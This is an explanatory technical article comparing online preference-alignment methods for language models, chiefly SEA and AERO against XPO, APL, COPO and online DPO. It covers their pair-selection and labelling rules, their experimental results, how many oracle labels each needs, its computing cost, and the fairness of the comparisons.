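ActiveUltraFeedback chose among answers that other models had written in advance. SEA and AERO instead choose among responses from the model being trained, and they update that model after every batch. Liu and colleagues released SEA (sample-efficient alignment) in November 2024 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year. AERO, released in 2026, adds a rule for deciding which prompts need the oracle. The SEA and AERO experiments compare Thompson sampling directly with two exploration bonuses, XPO's and COPO's.

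### How SEA chooses and labels a pair

SEA trains a language model alongside a reward ensemble of 20 small networks, which sit on top of a frozen transformer with 0.4 billion parameters. Each step handles a batch of 128 prompts:

1. Sample 20 responses to each prompt from the current language model.
2. Pick an ensemble member at random. Its highest-scoring response becomes the first of the pair.
3. Choose the second response. For a live service, pick another random member and take its favourite, redrawing if it is the same response. For paid labelling, take the response whose predicted result against the first varies most across the ensemble.
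4. Label the pair. The oracle labels all of the first 1,000 pairs and about 70% of later ones. A random ensemble member labels the rest.
5. Train the ensemble on the oracle's labels only, and the language model on both kinds.

Suppose the ensemble has two members, which give three responses these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Member 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

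If SEA draws member 1 first, the first response is A. The live rule pairs it with B, because neither member ranks C first. The user sees two good responses, but the members predict similar chances of A winning, 55% and 45%, so the label would provide little evidence about which member is right. The paid-labelling rule pairs A with C, where the members disagree more, predicting 95% and 52%. C may be a poor response, which would be a problem for a user but not for an annotator.

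The synthetic labels in step 4 provide extra training pairs without using the labelling budget, and make it more likely that the 20 candidates include something each member rates highly. Liu and colleagues compare this to Dyna, a reinforcement learning design from 1990 in which a learned model of the environment generates extra training data.

Liu and colleagues prove no regret bound for SEA. The nearest result is in *POETS* (2026), which proves that a KL-regularised form of Thompson sampling has total regret of order √(T · γ), where γ is the most information T rounds of feedback could give about the rewards. The bound assumes that the true rewards come from a known Gaussian distribution and averages over that distribution, so regret can be higher for particular reward functions. It also covers an idealised form of Thompson sampling, which SEA approximates with 20 networks and 20 sampled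 responses.

### The 2024 comparison with XPO and APL

Earlier tests of XPO and APL used only a few rounds of training, partly because there was no fast software for fully online training. Liu and colleagues built such software and ran every online method with frequent small updates. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and training started from Pythia models that had already learned to write summaries. The oracle was Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, the budget was 50,000 labels, and each experiment ran with three random seeds.

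XPO and APL ran only with the DPO loss, because neither works with the IPO or SLiC loss. The table compares the methods' performance with that of online DPO.

| Model size | XPO | APL | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Slightly higher final win rate | Needs far fewer labels | Best |
| 2.8 billion | Lower win rate | Smaller advantage | Best |
| 6.9 billion | Lower win rate | About equal | Best |

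Liu and colleagues published the win rates mainly as curves. At 1 billion parameters, models trained offline won about 70% of comparisons with the starting model under all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), and models trained online won more. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online DPO to reach the same win rate. It also beat online training with IPO and SLiC, but by a smaller margin.

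APL's advantage faded, and Oh and colleagues later found no consistent gain over random choice when they retested it on newer models. The evidence against XPO is weaker. Liu and colleagues used the settings recommended in the XPO paper, which came from three large rounds and may not suit hundreds of small updates. They also set β to 0.1 and started from models that already wrote reasonable summaries, conditions under which XPO's theory predicts little benefit.

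The ranking of XPO and APL also depended on the oracle. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as the labeller, APL learned quickly at first but then fell behind online DPO, while XPO finished ahead of online DPO. SEA still did best. The curves were noisier with this oracle, which Liu and colleagues attribute to randomness in its answers.

### Separating exploration from the extra reward model

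Unlike online DPO, SEA has a reward ensemble, chooses pairs from 20 candidates and uses synthetic labels. To separate the effects of these features, Liu and colleagues tested versions of SEA with only some of them on the 1-billion-parameter model, with DPO as the loss throughout.

| Version | Response at test time | Pair selection | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online DPO) | One from the trained model | Passive | No |
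| 2 | One from the trained model | Active | No |
| 3 (full SEA) | One from the trained model | Active | Yes |
| 4 | Ensemble's pick of several | Passive | No |
| 5 | Ensemble's pick of several | Active | No |
| 6 | Ensemble's pick of several | Active | Yes |

Version 2 beat version 1, and version 3 beat both. Version 2 adds both the ensemble and active selection to version 1, so that comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two additions. Versions 4 and 5 both train an ensemble and use it at test time, and version 5 beat version 4, so actively choosing pairs helps beyond the benefit of having a reward model. Version 6 beat version 5.

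A seventh version trained only the ensemble and left the language model fixed, as Google DeepMind's 2024 study did. It stopped improving once the ensemble converged, because the fixed model's responses got no better.

Synthetic labels may help simply because they let the language model train on about 43% more pairs for each oracle label. It is also unclear how much of the gain from active selection depends on measuring uncertainty. SEA chooses from 20 responses while passive sampling uses only two, and Google DeepMind's 2024 study found that comparing the most promising candidates helps even without uncertainty estimates. Testing a version of SEA that uses a single reward model to choose from the same 20 responses would settle how much uncertainty matters.

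Liu and colleagues compared three ways of using the ensemble: SEA's live rule, which is double Thompson sampling; its paid-labelling rule; and an uncertainty rule, which always picked the pair with the most uncertain reward gap. The live rule produced the best responses during data collection and the uncertainty rule the worst. The paid-labelling rule produced the best trained model, followed by the uncertainty rule and then the live rule.

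This helps explain why SEA succeeded when double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice for DPO in the comparison by Melikidze and colleagues. Liu and colleagues likewise found that pairing two similarly good responses makes training inefficient, partly because it produces smaller DPO gradients. SEA's main results use the paid-labelling rule, which Melikidze and colleagues did not test.

### How AERO decides which prompts need the oracle

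SEA chooses pairs carefully but sends prompts to the oracle at random, so a prompt is as likely to be labelled when the whole ensemble agrees on it as when the ensemble is split. AERO, by Singhal and colleagues at RMIT University, keeps SEA's ensemble and 20 candidates but replaces the random choice of prompts.

Each of the 20 ensemble members votes for its highest-scoring response. AERO then calculates the *vote entropy* for the prompt:

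vote entropy = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the share of votes for each response. A unanimous vote scores 0, an even split between two responses scores 0.69, and an even split between five scores 1.61. In one test run, the median prompt scored 0.41 and at least a tenth of prompts had unanimous votes.

To divide each batch into high and low scores, AERO uses Otsu's method, which dates from 1979 and was designed for separating light and dark areas of an image. It tries every cut-off and keeps the one with the largest value of

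w₀ · w₁ · (u₀ − u₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts below and above the cut-off, and u₀ and u₁ are their average scores. If six prompts score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2, the best cut-off lies between 0.2 and 0.7, with a value of 0.19. The next best is 0.15.

The two groups then follow different rules:

- **High disagreement:** AERO picks the first response by Thompson sampling and the second as the one whose reward gap from the first varies most across the ensemble. The oracle labels the pair.
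- **Low disagreement:** AERO picks the pair whose winner the ensemble predicts most confidently, and uses that prediction as the label.

As in SEA, AERO's ensemble learns only from the oracle's labels, so it can't reinforce its own mistakes directly. The oracle also labels everything in AERO's first eight batches, because the ensemble's disagreement means little before training.

A weakness of vote entropy is that the votes may split evenly between two almost identical responses, although neither is better. AERO therefore uses the average entropy of the members' individual predictions to exclude pairs that most members consider close to a tie. In the earlier example, it would exclude A and B, where the predictions are 55% and 45%, but keep A and C, where one member is confident. The filter can't distinguish a true tie from a pair that the members haven't yet learned to separate. AERO did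 only slightly worse without it.

### AERO against SEA, COPO and online DPO

Singhal and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts, with the same Skywork reward model serving as the oracle. The table shows final length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a separate judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The ± figures are standard errors over three runs. The other results, including all those for Llama-3-8B, come from single runs.

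| Method | Llama-3-8B | Labels | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.71 | 0 | 10.14 | 0 | 8.06 | 0 |
| Online DPO | 40.47 | 38,400 | 12.85 | 64,000 | 8.81 | 64,000 |
| COPO (adapted) | 38.85 | 38,400 | 12.50 ± 0.41 | 64,000 | 11.09 ± 0.46 | 64,000 |
| SEA | 44.36 | 27,300 | 14.23 ± 0.21 | 45,300 | 11.54 ± 0.50 | 45,300 |
| AERO | 44.39 | 18,300 | 15.32 ± 0.38 | 31,500 | 11.71 ± 0.43 | 27,300 |

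On Llama-3-8B, AERO and SEA finished level, but AERO used a third fewer labels. At 18,300 labels, AERO had made 300 updates, while SEA had made only 200 and scored 42.07. After 200 updates, AERO was slightly behind that score, at 40.89. AERO's advantage on this model is therefore that it gets more updates out of each label, since its updates are no better than SEA's.

Both methods appear to need far fewer labels than online DPO. After 100 updates, SEA reached a win rate of 40.56% with 9,300 labels and AERO reached 40.60% with 6,600, both slightly above online DPO's final result with 38,400. However, Xie and colleagues report that changing the random seed can move such win rates by 3 to 4 points, and the final gap with online DPO is about 4 points.

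The repeated runs on smaller models give mixed support. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, AERO's lead of 1.1 points over SEA is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real. On Llama-3.2-1B, AERO, SEA and COPO are too close to separate, and Singhal and colleagues don't claim a winner, though AERO used 40% fewer labels than SEA.

All four methods did less well on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. After adjustment for length and formatting, the untrained Llama-3-8B scored 17.0, online DPO 17.7, AERO 17.2, SEA 15.8 and COPO 15.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gain of almost 15 points on AlpacaEval 2 therefore did not carry over to different prompts and a different judge. Singhal and colleagues report no tests of mathematics or other general abilities, which preference training can damage while win rates rise.

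### Does it matter which prompts go to the oracle?

AERO could save labels simply because it asks for fewer of them. To test this, Singhal and colleagues ran a version on Llama-3.2-1B that sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random, with everything else unchanged. Over three seeds, AERO had a higher average win rate at every label count the two versions shared, and it did better over the whole range in each of the three paired runs. The oracle that supplied the labels also judged the win rates, but this is still the clearest evidence that disagreement identifies the prompts where labels are most useful.

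The exact cut-off matters less. AERO sends 46% of prompts on average, and always sending the 46% with the highest vote entropy gave almost the same final win rate. Singhal and colleagues then tried other shares, with one run each. The AERO row shows the range over three runs.

| Share of prompts sent to the oracle | Labels | Win rate after 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2 |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6 |
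| AERO (about 46%) | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6 |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8 |

AERO's automatic cut-off did no better than a fixed cut-off of 15%, which used less than 40% as many labels. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this, but defend Otsu's method on the grounds that developers don't have to tune it for each new model and dataset. The small differences in win rate could be noise. If so, the ensemble had learned most of what it needed from about 10,000 labels. The experiments don't include random choice at 15%, which would show whether disagreement still matters with so few labels.

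In a separate run of 100 updates, Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the ensemble's synthetic labels against the oracle, and 23.6% did not match. The oracle's verdicts contain no random noise, so these mismatches were the ensemble's errors. The checked labels were for the most confidently predicted pairs from the prompts with the least disagreement. Synthetic labels made up about 55% of the training pairs in the main Llama-3.2-1B runs. If the error rate was the same there, about 13% of all training pairs had the wrong label.

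AERO's synthetic labels come from the average of the ensemble, while SEA's come from single members. Liu and colleagues had worried that averaging would hide the disagreement that drives exploration. When Singhal and colleagues tried single-member labels in AERO, performance was slightly worse from about the middle of training. The concern may still apply to SEA, because AERO uses synthetic labels only where the members already mostly agree.

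### What the saving costs in computation

SEA and AERO generate 20 responses per prompt, compared with three for COPO and two for online DPO. The table gives approximate figures for one run on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Method | Responses generated | GPU hours | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 128,000 | 22 | 64,000 |
| COPO (adapted) | 192,000 | 33 | 64,000 |
| SEA | 1,280,000 | 57 | 45,300 |
| AERO | 1,280,000 | 53 | 27,300 |

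Compared with online DPO, AERO saves 36,700 labels but takes about 31 more GPU hours, which cost about $310 at $10 an hour. At Lambert's prices, the labels would cost $36,700 or more from people but less than $367 from a language model. AERO is therefore clearly worthwhile with human annotators, but would roughly break even at best if a language model supplied the labels.

The additional computation doesn't fully explain AERO's lead. When the oracle's win rates are compared at equal computing time, online DPO did better for the first 12 GPU hours of each run, but AERO was ahead after that.

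### How fair the comparisons are

COPO is at the greatest disadvantage. In the original method, Bai and colleagues retrain the network that estimates counts after every round, so the bonus for a type of response shrinks as the model writes it more often. Singhal and colleagues trained that network once, on 5,000 responses from the starting model, and then froze it, so their bonus favours responses that were unusual at the start, however often the model has written them since. They chose the frozen version because it did slightly better than one with continual updates, and they tuned the bonus's weight. Even so, the results are weak evidence about count-based exploration as Bai and colleagues designed it. The adapted version also chose from three responses instead of 20, so it may have trailed SEA more because it had fewer candidates than because of how it explored.

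In nearly all these experiments, the oracle was a reward model, which always gives the same label to the same pair, unlike human annotators. Noisier labels would probably hurt AERO more than online DPO, because errors in the oracle's labels would also make the ensemble's synthetic labels less accurate. Only SEA's test with GPT-4o-mini used a less predictable oracle.

Each team also tested its own method against rivals it had implemented itself. SEA's lead over online DPO has the best support, because Singhal and colleagues, who tested SEA as a rival to their own method, found the same lead on three newer models and a different task. They adapted parts of Liu and colleagues' code, so the replication isn't fully independent. No other team has yet replicated AERO's lead over SEA.

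Exploration bonuses were mainly designed to find good responses that the starting model almost never generates, but neither comparison checked whether a method found such responses. XPO's bonus can in principle make them common, while SEA and AERO can use one only if it appears among their 20 samples. Both comparisons also used β = 0.1 and models that could already do the task.
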